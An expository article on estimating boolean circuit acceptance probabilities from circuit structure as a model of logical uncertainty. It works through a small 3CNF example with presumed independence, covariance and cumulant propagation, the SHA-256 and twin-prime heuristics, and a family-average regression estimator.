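# Deductive estimation of boolean circuit output probabilities as a model of bounded logical uncertainty

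## Circuits, acceptance probabilities and uncertainty about computations

A boolean circuit is a fixed sequence of AND, OR and NOT operations that turns n input bits into one output bit. It accepts an input if the output is 1 and rejects it otherwise. The acceptance probability of a circuit C, written p(C), is the fraction of the 2^n possible inputs that C accepts. Deductive estimation is the problem of finding a sensible estimate of p(C) by reasoning from the circuit's structure when calculating p(C) exactly would take too much computation.

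The problem is recent. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, proposed circuits as a simple setting for studying a much broader problem: mathematicians often make well-founded guesses about quantities they cannot calculate, such as the number of twin primes below some bound, but there is no formal account of what makes such a guess good. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety, and are mainly interested in reasoning about neural networks. They treat circuits as a stepping stone, as propositional logic is to logics with quantifiers.

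### A small formula and its count

Each operation in a circuit is a gate, which can use only the input bits and the outputs of earlier gates. Since there are no loops, one pass through the gates in order gives the output. The size of a circuit is its number of gates.

Many of the examples in this subject are circuits of an especially regular kind. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is an OR of literals. A 3CNF (the letters stand for conjunctive normal form) joins clauses of three literals each by AND. Here is one with two clauses and four variables, which will serve as the running example:

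F = (x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or x2 or x4)

With two-input ANDs and ORs, F takes six gates: two ORs for the left clause, a NOT and two ORs for the right clause, and an AND to join them. On the input 1001, meaning x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 0, x4 = 1, the left clause is true because of x1 and the right clause is true because of x4, so F outputs 1. On 1010, every literal in the right clause is false, so F outputs 0.

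F has 16 possible inputs, and counting the ones it rejects is quickest. The left clause fails only if x1, x2 and x3 are all 0, which leaves x4 free and gives two inputs, 0000 and 0001. The right clause fails only if x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x4 = 0, which leaves x3 free and gives 1000 and 1010. The two pairs don't overlap, because x1 is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. So F rejects 4 inputs and accepts 12, and p(F) = 12/16 = 3/4.

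A partial assignment A fixes some of the inputs and leaves the others free, and C[A] denotes the circuit that remains. With x2 fixed to 1, both clauses of F hold whatever the other variables are, so p(F[x2 = 1]) = 1. With x2 fixed to 0, the formula becomes (x1 or x3) and (not x1 or x4), which accepts 4 of its 8 inputs, so p(F[x2 = 0]) = 1/2. The average of 1 and 1/2 is 3/4, which equals p(F). For every circuit and every free variable, the acceptance probability is the average of the two probabilities obtained by fixing that variable to 0 and to 1, because the two values split the inputs into equal halves. When all the variables are fixed, the acceptance probability is the circuit's output, 0 or 1.

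### Two things that go by the name of probability

The equality p(F) = 3/4 is a fact of arithmetic and would hold even if nobody had counted the accepted inputs. Chance is involved only if someone picks an input at random.

An estimate of p(C) is a degree of belief about a fixed number, held by a reasoner who has had time to notice only some things about C. The notation G(C | Π) denotes this estimate, where G is the procedure that makes it and Π is the set of arguments about C available to G. Adding an argument to Π can change the estimate but not p(C).

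The difference is clearest for a circuit that ignores its inputs. Suppose C puts a fixed string through a million rounds of scrambling and outputs the last bit. Then p(C) is either 0 or 1. Someone who has not run C and sees nothing in it that favours either answer can reasonably estimate 1/2, even though they know the true value is not 1/2. Such an estimate behaves like an expected value, the average of the possible answers weighted by how likely each one seems. One can also read it as a degree of belief that C will output 1 on an unknown input, and Christiano and colleagues regard the two readings as essentially equivalent.

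Someone who has not run the scrambling circuit has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something that their knowledge already settles but that they have not computed or proved. Someone uncertain about a coin toss, by contrast, lacks a fact about the world. Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty, because it requires anyone who is certain of some premises to be just as certain of everything that follows from them, and p(F) = 3/4 follows from the definition of F. There are formal theories of logical uncertainty, such as logical induction. Circuits are a clean case for any such theory because the unknown quantity has an exact definition and, for a formula as small as F, anyone can check the answer.

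### What is cheap and what is hard

Running a circuit once is cheap, since the work grows only in proportion to the number of gates. Sampling is cheap too. Draw N inputs independently and uniformly at random, run C on each, and let q be the fraction that C accepts. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws can stray, then gives

Pr(|q − p(C)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nε²).

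N = ln(200)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 26,500, samples are enough to estimate p(C) to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. This bound does not depend on the number of input bits n, so the same number of samples is enough for a circuit with a thousand input bits, which has far too many possible inputs to list.

Sampling can estimate circuits' acceptance probabilities efficiently even when an adversary chooses the circuits. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) treats the case where the adversary chooses k circuits one at a time, each after seeing the estimates for the previous ones. With probability 1 − δ, every estimate is still within ε of the true value, and the running time grows as (log k + log(1/δ))/ε² times the total size of the circuits, plus an overhead that does not depend on their size. In *Algorithms for Circuits and Circuits for Algorithms*, a survey that grew out of a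 2014 conference paper, Williams knew of no deterministic method for unrestricted circuits that did substantially better than trying every input, even for an error of 1/10.

Sampling controls the additive error, which is the difference between the estimate and the true probability. If p(C) is 1/2^256, the sample will almost certainly contain no accepted input, so the estimate will be 0. That is well within 0.01 of the truth, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether C accepts any input.

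P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the problem. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Satisfiability, the question whether C accepts any input, is in NP because an accepted input serves as a certificate. It is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Deciding satisfiability means deciding whether p(C) is 0 or at least 1/2^n, since no value in between is possible. The obvious method is to run C on all 2^n inputs. When Williams wrote, no known algorithm for circuits in general was asymptotically faster. The best known algorithm for 3CNFs was faster, but still took about 1.308^n steps.

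PP (probabilistic polynomial time) contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a circuit accepts more than half of its inputs. A few hundred samples can distinguish p(C) = 0.6 from p(C) = 0.4, but not p(C) = 1/2 from p(C) = 1/2 + 1/2^n, where the difference is a single input. An algorithm that always decided this question correctly could be used to compute p(C) exactly. Adding dummy inputs moves the threshold from one half to any other fraction, so a binary search finds the number of accepted inputs in about n + 1 questions. Exact counting is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P"), meaning at least as hard as every problem of counting certificates, even for 3CNFs. PP contains NP, so P = PP would imply P = NP. Assuming P ≠ PP is therefore safer than the more famous assumption that P ≠ NP.

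F avoids this difficulty because its two clauses rule out non-overlapping sets of inputs, each 1/8 of the total, so its acceptance probability is 1 − 1/8 − 1/8 = 3/4. With k clauses, the sets can overlap in complicated ways, and correcting for the overlaps by inclusion–exclusion can take up to 2^k − 1 terms.

### Inductive and deductive estimates

Sampling gives an inductive estimate of p(C) by running the circuit on some inputs and generalising from the outputs, without using the circuit's structure. A deductive estimate is built from deductive arguments, which are formally stated observations about that structure that bear on p(C).

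For F, such an argument might start with x2, which appears without negation in both clauses. F therefore accepts whenever x2 = 1, which is half of the inputs. If x2 = 0, either value of x1 satisfies one clause, and the other then depends on a single variable, which equals 1 for half of the remaining inputs. The total is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

This argument is a proof, which is one kind of deductive argument, but for most interesting circuits a proof is too much to hope for. Christiano and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a widely used hash function that scrambles its input into a string of 256 bits. Calculating exactly how often the string is all zeros looks hopeless. However, the operations inside SHA-256 produce unbiased bits if their own inputs are unbiased and unrelated. If we treat those inputs as unrelated until somebody shows otherwise (the presumption of independence), we estimate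 the probability of all zeros to be 1/2^256.

Christiano and colleagues concede that if a circuit outputs 1 on each of a thousand random inputs, that is much more convincing evidence that p(C) is close to 1 than a deductive estimate would be, because a deductive estimate can always have missed something important. They give two reasons for wanting deductive estimates even though sampling is so effective.

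Sampling is impractical for distinguishing very small probabilities. Telling p(C) = 1/2^256 from p(C) = 1/2^512 takes about 2^256 samples, and a machine that had taken a billion samples a second since the Big Bang would have taken fewer than 2^89. But if one circuit outputs the AND of 256 unbiased and apparently unrelated bits, and another outputs the AND of 512, we can quickly tell them apart by looking at their structure.

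The other reason is that a deductive argument may show why the circuit accepts. Sampling F's outputs gives only a number near 0.75. The argument above also sorts the accepted inputs by why F accepts them: it accepts 0100 because of x2, and 1001 because x1 satisfies one clause and x4 the other. Cryptographic obfuscation keeps a circuit's behaviour but makes its wiring unreadable. Sampling works equally well on the obfuscated circuit, so it cannot provide an understanding of the structure, whereas an efficient proof that the circuit always outputs 1 would have to undo the obfuscation.

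Christiano and colleagues distinguish deductive from inductive estimation by the direction of the inference. Deductive estimation works forwards from the definition of the circuit to its outputs, while inductive estimation works backwards from observed outputs to some unidentified feature of the circuit that must be producing them. The difference does not lie in the use of randomness, because one could sample at a fixed list of random-looking inputs and learn just as much.

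The deductive and inductive effects can differ enormously in size. Suppose a circuit C has 256 inputs, and the initial estimate of its output on each of them is 1/2. Someone then computes the output on a thousand inputs and gets 1 every time. Since p(C) is an average over 2^256 outputs, the deductive effect replaces a thousand of those halves with ones, which raises the estimate by 1000/2^257. The inductive effect raises the estimate nearly to 1. Unlike the deductive effect, it also depends on how the thousand inputs were chosen.

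Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot define the distinction formally, and exhaustive checking is a difficult case for it. Checking all 2^n inputs one by one proves the value of p(C), so it counts as a deductive argument, but it explains almost nothing. They answer that explanation comes in degrees and that an argument as long as the exhaustive check is a bad one. This seems right, but the second reason still rests largely on intuition about what counts as an explanation, an intuition the first reason does not need.

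### An estimator as a relative of the proof checker

Christiano and colleagues use a proof checker as the model for an algorithm that produces deductive estimates. A proof checker takes a mathematical statement and an alleged proof, both in a formal language, and reports whether the proof proves the statement, disproves it, or does neither. It does not look for proofs. Finding them is left to someone else and is usually far harder than checking them.

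A deductive estimator takes a circuit C and a set Π of deductive arguments, much as a proof verifier takes a statement and a proof, and returns a number G(C | Π) as its estimate of the circuit's acceptance probability. (The original term, "heuristic estimator", is broader, since its bare definition would include even a sampling procedure.) Like proofs, the arguments must be written in a formal language. The estimator's task is to weigh the arguments in Π, and finding good ones is a separate task, as it is with proofs. An estimator that ran the circuit 26,500 times would return an accurate number but fail at its task, because it would not have used the arguments.

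An estimate can therefore be no more sophisticated than the arguments behind it. For example, a crude estimator might assign 1/2 to every input it has no argument about. When Π is empty, its estimate for F is 1/2. If Π contains only the observation that x2 = 1 guarantees acceptance, the estimate rises to 3/4, which is exactly right, though partly by luck. If Π instead contains only the equally true observation that F rejects whenever x1, x2 and x3 are all 0, the estimate falls to 7/16, which is further from the truth than 1/2.

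The estimator resembles a proof checker but differs in two ways. It must output a number even when it has no arguments, whereas a checker can leave a question undecided. Deductive arguments are also always open to revision, unlike a valid proof, which settles a question permanently. If Alice gives a reason to think p(C) is high and Bob gives a reason to think it is low, the estimator has to combine the two, which is why it takes a set of arguments rather than a single argument.

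This also makes it harder to say what a correct estimator would be. A proof checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of something false. This test doesn't work for an estimator, because a sensible estimate may turn out to be wrong. Christiano and colleagues instead asked for coherence, meaning that estimates for different quantities should fit together roughly as expected values do and should take proper account of any proofs among the arguments. They listed six coherence properties, two of them stated only informally, and knew of no estimator that had them all.

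## Estimating gate by gate under presumed independence

The first proposal for an estimator starts from a default that mathematicians use constantly, mostly without stating it. Let X and Y be two quantities that vary with the circuit's input, such as the outputs of two gates, and let E[X] be the average of X over all inputs. If the estimator has no argument about how X and Y are related, it estimates

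E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y].

This is how Christiano and colleagues state the presumption of independence. When X and Y are bits, XY is 1 only if both are 1, so this is the ordinary rule for multiplying the probabilities of independent events. X and Y may not be independent, but someone who has to give an estimate has no more reason to go above the product than below it.

The exact equation has one more term. The covariance Cov(X, Y) is the average of (X − E[X])·(Y − E[Y]). It is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For any X and Y,

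E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The presumption of independence sets the covariance to 0. If an argument then shows that the covariance has some other value, the estimator adds that value.

The formula F, with clauses (x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or x2 or x4), needs one such correction. Each clause fails on 1/8 of the inputs and holds on 7/8, so the default estimate is 7/8 × 7/8 = 49/64. But the two clauses never fail together, because x1 would have to be both 0 and 1. If they were independent, both would fail on 1/64 of the inputs. The covariance of the two failures is therefore 0 − 1/64 = −1/64, and the covariance of the two clauses is the same, because negating both bits leaves their covariance unchanged. Adding this covariance to the default estimate gives 48/64, which is exactly p(F).

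Terence Tao had stated the default, and a way of correcting it, in a 2012 blog post on the ABC conjecture. His "basic heuristic" treats events as independent if there is no obvious reason for them to be strongly correlated. If there is such a reason, his "advanced heuristic" treats them as independent once we fix whatever causes the correlation. For F, that means fixing x1. If x1 = 0, the right clause is certain to hold and the left holds with probability 3/4. If x1 = 1, these probabilities are swapped, so the average is again 3/4. Christiano and colleagues want a formal system that contains both of Tao's heuristics.

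A correction can also come in stages. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), works through a larger example. Eight input bits feed two halves of a circuit, and an OR gate joins the halves. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates with some NOTs. If we know nothing about the gates, each half is as likely to output 1 as 0, so the default estimate for the OR is 3/4.

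Someone then notices that each input bit that enters the top half unchanged enters the bottom half negated, and vice versa, while the later NOTs match. Corresponding signals therefore start with a correlation of −1 (correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1). If each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, the correlation halves at every layer, which leaves −1/8 at the final gate. That is a covariance of −1/32, which raises the estimate to 3/4 + 1/32 = 0.78125. Someone later notices that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top. The correlation at the final gate is therefore −1, and the estimate becomes 1.

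### Propagating means

To turn the default into an algorithm, apply it at every gate. Start each input bit at 1/2 and go through the gates in order. If a gate's inputs have estimates a and b, then

- NOT gives 1 − a,
- AND gives ab,
- OR gives 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

On F, the first OR of each clause gives 3/4, the second gives 7/8, and the final AND gives 49/64. The method takes one small calculation per gate. The result is exact if no input bit reaches any gate by two different routes, because the inputs to every gate are then independent.

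Otherwise it can be badly wrong even on a tiny circuit. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a circuit with three input bits has two AND gates feeding an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Each AND gets the correct estimate of 3/8, so the XOR gets 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64. The true value is 1/4, because the two ANDs share an input and agree more often than independent gates would.

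### Propagating covariances

For the refinements, Christiano and colleagues switch to arithmetic circuits, whose gates add and multiply real numbers. The circuits' inputs are independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The same algebra describes boolean circuits, since AND is xy, NOT is 1 − x, and OR is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y).

Multiplying means is a crude method here. If a circuit squares one of its inputs, the method multiplies 0 by 0 and estimates 0, although the average of the square is 1. Covariance propagation fixes this by storing an estimated mean μ for every node and an estimated covariance σ for every pair of nodes. At a sum gate, it adds the means, and it adds the covariances with each other node. At a product gate k, which multiplies nodes i and j, the mean is

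μ_k = μ_i·μ_j + σ_ij,

which is exact if the stored values are. The covariance of k with some other node l is

σ_kl = σ_il·μ_j + μ_i·σ_jl.

This second rule needs a new presumption because the true covariance also depends on the three-way relationship among i, j and l. The rule is correct if the three are jointly Gaussian. The paper assumes this mainly because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with the given means and covariances, which roughly means that it adds the least structure. With n gates there are about n²/2 pairs, so the running time grows as n².

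F shows how much can depend on the trio. Give each input bit its true mean of 1/2 and variance of 1/4. Let A = (1 − x1)(1 − x2), which is 1 if x1 and x2 are both 0, and let B = x1(1 − x2), which is 1 if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The left clause fails if A = 1 and x3 = 0, and the right clause fails if B = 1 and x4 = 0. A has covariance −1/8 with x1 and +1/8 with 1 − x2, so the rule gives

Cov(A, B) = (−1/8)(1/2) + (1/2)(1/8) = 0.

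The shared x2 makes the two failures more likely to occur together, while x1 makes them less likely to. Under this rule the two effects cancel, so the estimate for F is still 49/64. In fact, A and B are never both 1, and their covariance is −1/16.

### Propagating cumulants

The missing information is in the third cumulant. The joint cumulant κ of a group of variables is the part of their average product that smaller groups do not account for. For one variable it is the mean, for two it is the covariance, and for three it is the κ(X, Y, Z) that makes this equation true:

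E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X, Y)E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X] + κ(X, Y, Z).

The average product of a larger group of variables is a sum over every way of dividing the group into subgroups, where each term is the product of the subgroups' cumulants. If some of the variables in a group are independent of the rest, the group's joint cumulant is 0. Christiano and colleagues therefore generalise the presumption of independence by treating every cumulant as 0 until there is a reason to think otherwise. Jointly Gaussian variables have no nonzero cumulants above second order, so covariance propagation is the special case that tracks cumulants only up to second order.

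Cumulant propagation works through the gates in the same way. Let S be a group of other nodes. At a sum gate,

κ(x_a + x_b, S) = κ(x_a, S) + κ(x_b, S).

At a product gate,

κ(x_a·x_b, S) = κ(x_a, x_b, S) + Σ κ(x_a, S1)·κ(x_b, S2),

where the sum runs over all ways of splitting S into two parts S1 and S2, either of which may be empty. If S is a single node, this is the covariance rule with κ(x_a, x_b, S) added.

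For F, the extra term is κ(x1, 1 − x2, A). Since A is itself a product, the same rule applies, and only one of its terms is nonzero: Cov(1 − x1, x1) × Cov(1 − x2, 1 − x2) = −1/4 × 1/4 = −1/16. So Cov(A, B) is −1/16, the correct value. x3 and x4 are each 0 half the time, independently of everything else, which reduces the covariance of the two failures to −1/64. The estimate for F is now exactly 48/64.

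There are about n^k groups of k nodes, so tracking all of them soon takes too much computation. A deductive argument is a list of the groups whose cumulants are worth tracking, and the estimator sets all other cumulants to 0. It combines arguments by merging their lists. With pairs only, the running time falls from n² to roughly the size of the circuit plus the number of listed pairs. With larger groups, it grows roughly as the square of the number of listed groups, which can be polynomial when tracking every group would take exponential time. The argument that corrects F is a short list that includes the trio x1, 1 − x2 and A.

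This is a very limited language for arguments, and Christiano and colleagues offer it mainly as an illustration. They say that covariances often gave much more reasonable estimates than means alone on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and that higher cumulants helped further, but they do not include the experiments. They also have no theorem that any of these methods is better than nothing, and they concede that it is easy to construct circuits on which covariance propagation is worse than nothing.

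### Impossible estimates

A more basic problem is that the estimates can be impossible. Suppose that three events each have probability 1/4 and that an argument shows that no two of them can happen together. Each pair then has covariance 0 − 1/16 = −1/16. If the third cumulant stays at its default of 0, the estimated probability that all three happen is

1/64 − 3 × (1/16 × 1/4) = −1/32.

The true probability is 0. Every fact that went into the estimate was correct, and the default still turned them into a negative probability.

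Christiano and colleagues study the same failure using squares, whose average can't be negative. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9, and no argument lists the pair X and Z. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is −1.2 + 2·Cov(X, Z), so the default covariance of 0 gives −1.2. But X and Z are both strongly correlated with Y, so they should also be correlated with each other. The maximum-entropy guess for their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the average to 0.42.

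For covariances, this repair takes only polynomial time, whether one computes the maximum-entropy distribution or tracks every pair. For higher cumulants, Christiano and colleagues know of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown, and sometimes no maximum-entropy distribution exists. Suppose a variable X has mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of 0. If the sixth defaults to 0, the estimated average of (100X − X³)² is thousands below zero, which is impossible for a square. There is no maximum-entropy distribution to supply a better value, because giving X a tiny chance of being enormous can match the known cumulants while bringing the entropy as close as one likes to that of a Gaussian. As that chance shrinks, the sixth cumulant grows without limit.

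Replacing each negative estimate with 0 does not solve the problem. It discards all the information that went into the estimate and amounts to assuming that the unexamined terms exactly cancel the ones already counted. The estimate for the square would also no longer equal the sum of the estimates for its parts.

### SHA-256

The argument for SHA-256, a hash function with 256 output bits, uses only the basic presumption, but uses it many times. SHA-256 repeatedly applies a few simple operations, such as XOR, the majority of three bits and addition modulo 2^32. Each produces uniformly random outputs if its inputs are uniformly random and independent. XOR outputs 1 on two of its four possible inputs, and majority on four of its eight. Adding every 32-bit number in turn to a fixed one gives each possible result exactly once. Presuming independence at each step therefore gives uniformly random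 output bits.

The argument treats each operation as a unit, which matters because applying the gate rules within an operation can give the wrong probability. One way to build the majority of a, b and c is (a and b) or (c and (a or b)). The gate rules assign 1/4 to the first bracket and 3/8 to the second, so they assign 1 − 3/4 × 5/8 = 17/32 to the whole. The correct answer is 1/2, and the rules get it wrong because a and b each appear twice. This error would matter little in SHA-256, because adding a uniformly random number that we presume independent makes the result uniform again.

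If the 256 output bits are also independent of one another, a random input gives all zeros with probability 2^-256. If we also presume that different inputs behave independently, we can estimate the answer to the yes-or-no question of whether any 256-bit input gives all zeros. The estimated probability of a yes is 1 − (1 − 2^-256)^(2^256), or about 63%.

The structural estimate can distinguish a probability of 2^-256 from one of 2^-512, which sampling cannot do because no feasible sample would include a single all-zeros output. The estimate also changes with small discoveries. For example, if an argument shows that two of the 256 bits are almost always equal, the estimate roughly doubles, to 2^-255.

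Christiano and colleagues expect that arguments shifting the estimate by around 2^-256 are easy to find, but that one raising it to 2^-128 would be a major development in cryptanalysis. So most of the confidence in the estimate comes from cryptographers' failure to find exploitable structure in SHA-256, and little from the calculation.

### Twin primes

For prime numbers, the relevant structure is known, so one can see how the estimate improves. Suppose a circuit's input encodes a 44-digit number k in the range from e^100 to e^101, and the circuit outputs 1 only when k is prime and k + 2 is prime too. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln k of the integers near k is prime, or about 1% here. Presuming that the primality of k and of k + 2 are independent gives an estimated acceptance probability of 1% × 1% = 0.01%.

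Accounting for divisibility by 2 raises the estimate to 0.02%. If k is prime, it is odd, so k + 2 is also odd, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as an arbitrary one.

Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate instead. A prime k of this size leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, k + 2 is a multiple of 3. So k + 2 is not divisible by 3 with probability 1/2, compared with 2/3 for an arbitrary number. The correction factor is therefore 3/4, which brings the estimate to 0.015%. For 5, one of the four possible remainders makes k + 2 a multiple of 5, so the factor is (3/4)/(4/5) = 15/16 and the estimate becomes about 0.0141%.

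In general, an odd prime q contributes a factor of

((q − 2)/(q − 1)) / ((q − 1)/q) = 1 − 1/(q − 1)².

The factors approach 1 so quickly that their product over all odd primes converges to the twin prime constant, which *An Amazing Prime Heuristic* (2021) gives as about 0.6601618. Multiplying this constant by the factor of 2 for evenness gives about 1.32, which raises the original estimate to about 0.0132%. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture predicts this density. The conjecture agrees well with counts of twin primes, but nobody has proved it.

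Without such corrections, the presumption can be completely wrong. *Are There Infinitely Many Primes?* (2007) makes this point about the Cramér model, which treats each number n as prime with an independent probability of 1/ln n. For an odd prime p, the model gives p + 1 a positive chance of being prime, but p + 1 is even. Christiano and colleagues note that the reasoning used for twin primes would also predict, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3. A probability produced this way accounts for chance variation, such as in the number of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100 (about one is expected), but not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a correlation.

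The overlooked fact in that example is trivial, but such facts can also be deep. The presumption implies that a³ + b³ = c³ almost certainly has solutions in positive integers, though very few. A search up to a million finds none, which had only about a 5% chance by the same estimate. The reason is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimated probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0. The presumption also correctly predicts rare solutions to a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, which Euler conjectured in 1769 had none. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution has d = 422,481.

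### The open problem

Christiano and colleagues ask for an estimator that would accept arguments like these without also accepting bad ones. Let G(X | Π) be its estimate of any formally defined quantity X, of which p(C) is one example. The six coherence properties they want it to have are these:

- If X is a constant written out as a number, the estimate is that number.
- The estimate is linear: G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π) for all constants a and b.
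- The estimator respects proofs. Any proof that X ≥ 0 has a corresponding argument π, and G(X | Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π contains π.
- Adding an argument that is irrelevant to X does not change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments does not change it either.
- If Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π)·G(Y | Π).

The first property is weaker than it looks. As Christiano, Hilton and colleagues point out in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), it requires an estimate of 2 for the expression 2, but not an estimate of 4 for the expression 2·2, which takes a calculation. Only the fourth and sixth properties lack a formal statement, and they rely on the words "irrelevant" and "related". By the 2022 paper's own assessment, cumulant propagation has every listed property except respect for proofs, since it can assign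 a negative average to a square.

Even all six might not make an estimator reasonable, so the paper adds a more direct test. Take a quantity X, an informal argument that mathematicians find convincing, and the value μ that this argument gives. The estimator passes if someone can write the argument formally as some π such that

G(X | Π) ≈ μ for every set Π that contains π.

The words "every set" make the test demanding. Once the estimator has the good argument, adding misleading ones should not move its estimate away from μ. The test is fair only where a large revision would astonish experts, as it would for the density of twin primes. One could also cheat by writing the right answers into the estimator, so Christiano and colleagues planned to keep a private set of examples for testing.

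Christiano, Neyman and Xu took a random sample of the 105 unsolved problems in number theory that Wikipedia listed, and estimated that they could find a convincing argument from presumed independence for more than 75%. The Cramér model alone would justify about 30%. They rightly warn against taking these figures too seriously, because they were judging their own arguments by their own sense of what is convincing, which a formal estimator is supposed to replace.

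## Estimating a formula from the average of its family

No theorem guarantees that cumulant propagation's estimates are better than nothing. In 2024 Eric Neyman, one of the three people who proposed it, described an estimator for boolean circuits that has a guarantee, but only on average over many circuits. A whole family of circuits is often easier to analyse than any single member. If p(C) is too hard to compute, one can place C in a family whose average acceptance probability is easy to compute, then adjust that average for how C differs from a typical member. The adjustment uses least-squares regression, the standard statistical method for combining several measurements into one prediction.

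### The family average

Neyman's example is the family of all 3CNFs that have the same variables in the same places but can differ in the signs of their literals. A literal's sign is positive if the variable appears as it is and negative if it appears negated. A 3CNF with k clauses has 3k literals, so its family has 2^(3k) formulas. The running example F = (x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or x2 or x4) has six literals, so its family has 64 members.

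The average acceptance probability of such a family is (7/8)^k. To prove this, fix any input and choose the signs by tossing coins. A clause fails only if all three of its literals are false on that input, which happens for exactly one of the eight choices of its signs, so the clause holds with probability 7/8. Different clauses use different coin tosses, so all k clauses hold with probability (7/8)^k. This is true for every input, so it is also true on average over the inputs.

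For F the family average is 49/64, the same number that the gate rules gave. Applying the gate rules required assuming that F's two clauses are independent, which is false. The family average relies on independence that can be proved for randomly chosen signs, but using it as an estimate for F assumes that F is a typical member of its family.

The family has only 64 members, so we can check how typical F is. The two clauses can fail together only if x1 and x2 each have the same sign in both. This is true of 16 formulas, and their acceptance probability is 52/64. The other 48 formulas, including F, have an acceptance probability of 48/64.

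### One feature for each variable

To improve on the family average, Neyman uses features, which are numbers that one can compute efficiently from a circuit. The feature φ_i(C) is the average acceptance probability of all the family members that agree with C on every sign of x_i. It is easy to compute by setting x_i to 1 and to 0 in turn and averaging the results:

- φ1(F) = 48/64, by the same calculation as when Tao's advanced heuristic fixed x1. The other literals now have random signs, but this does not change the result.
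- For φ2(F), setting x2 = 1 satisfies both clauses. Setting x2 = 0 leaves two literals in each, so both hold with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. The average of 1 and 9/16 is 50/64.
- x3 appears only once, and its sign makes no difference to the average, so φ3 = 49/64. The same goes for φ4.

More generally, suppose x_i appears with a positive sign in a clauses and with a negative sign in b others. Then

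φ_i = (7/8)^(k − a − b) × ½·[(3/4)^a + (3/4)^b].

For a given number of appearances, this is smallest when the signs are evenly split and largest when they are all the same. If they are all the same, one value of x_i satisfies every clause that contains x_i.

### Why the updates add up

Write m for the family average. Each feature suggests an update, φ_i − m, and the estimator has to decide how much weight w_i to give it. Least squares picks the weights that minimise the average squared error of

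m + Σ w_i·(φ_i − m)

over the family. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives one equation for each feature:

Cov(p, φ_i) = Σ_j w_j·Cov(φ_i, φ_j).

These covariances are taken over formulas picked at random from the family, whereas the covariances in gate-by-gate propagation were taken over random inputs.

The features are uncorrelated, so we can solve these equations without inverting the features' covariance matrix, which is required in general. φ_i depends only on the signs of x_i, and the signs of different variables are independent across the family, so Cov(φ_i, φ_j) = 0 whenever i and j differ. Each equation reduces to Cov(p, φ_i) = w_i·Var(φ_i), where Var(φ_i) is the covariance of φ_i with itself.

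The features are also calibrated, meaning that if we collect all the formulas with a particular value of φ_i, their average acceptance probability is that value. This follows from the definition of φ_i as an average over formulas that share the signs of x_i. So if φ_i is above m by some amount, p is above m by the same amount on average. Hence Cov(p, φ_i) = Var(φ_i), and the weight is 1. (If a feature never varies, like φ3 here, its update is always 0 and its weight doesn't matter.) With n variables, the estimate is therefore

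p̂(C) = m + Σ (φ_i − m) = Σ φ_i − (n − 1)·m.

Neyman compares this to combining the forecasts of n experts who start from the same prior, m. Expert i learns only the signs of x_i and reports φ_i. Since the experts' information doesn't overlap, we can add their updates without counting anything twice.

For F, the estimate is (48 + 50 + 49 + 49 − 3 × 49)/64 = 49/64, while the true value is 48/64. The opposite signs of x1 lower the estimate by 1/64 and the matching signs of x2 raise it by 1/64, so the estimate equals the family average.

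F is an unlucky case. If x1 and x2 both have matching signs, the estimate is 51/64 and the truth is 52/64. If neither does, the estimate is 47/64 and the truth is 48/64. The estimate is wrong by exactly 1/64 for all 64 formulas, but it still accounts for two thirds of the variance in their acceptance probabilities.

### Looking at two variables together

The remaining error comes from treating x1 and x2 separately. One variable with opposite signs is enough to prevent the clauses from failing together, so if x1 has opposite signs, the signs of x2 don't matter. Let φ12 be the average over the formulas that agree with F on the signs of both x1 and x2. The four such formulas, one for each choice of signs for x3 and x4, all have an acceptance probability of 48/64, so φ12 = 48/64 = p(F). Averaging over formulas with the same signs of x1 and x2 also gives the exact answer for every other member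 of the family.

The update from φ12 repeats some of what φ1 and φ2 have already contributed, so we add only the new part, which is φ12 − φ1 − φ2 + m = (48 − 48 − 50 + 49)/64 = −1/64. Adding it to 49/64 gives 48/64.

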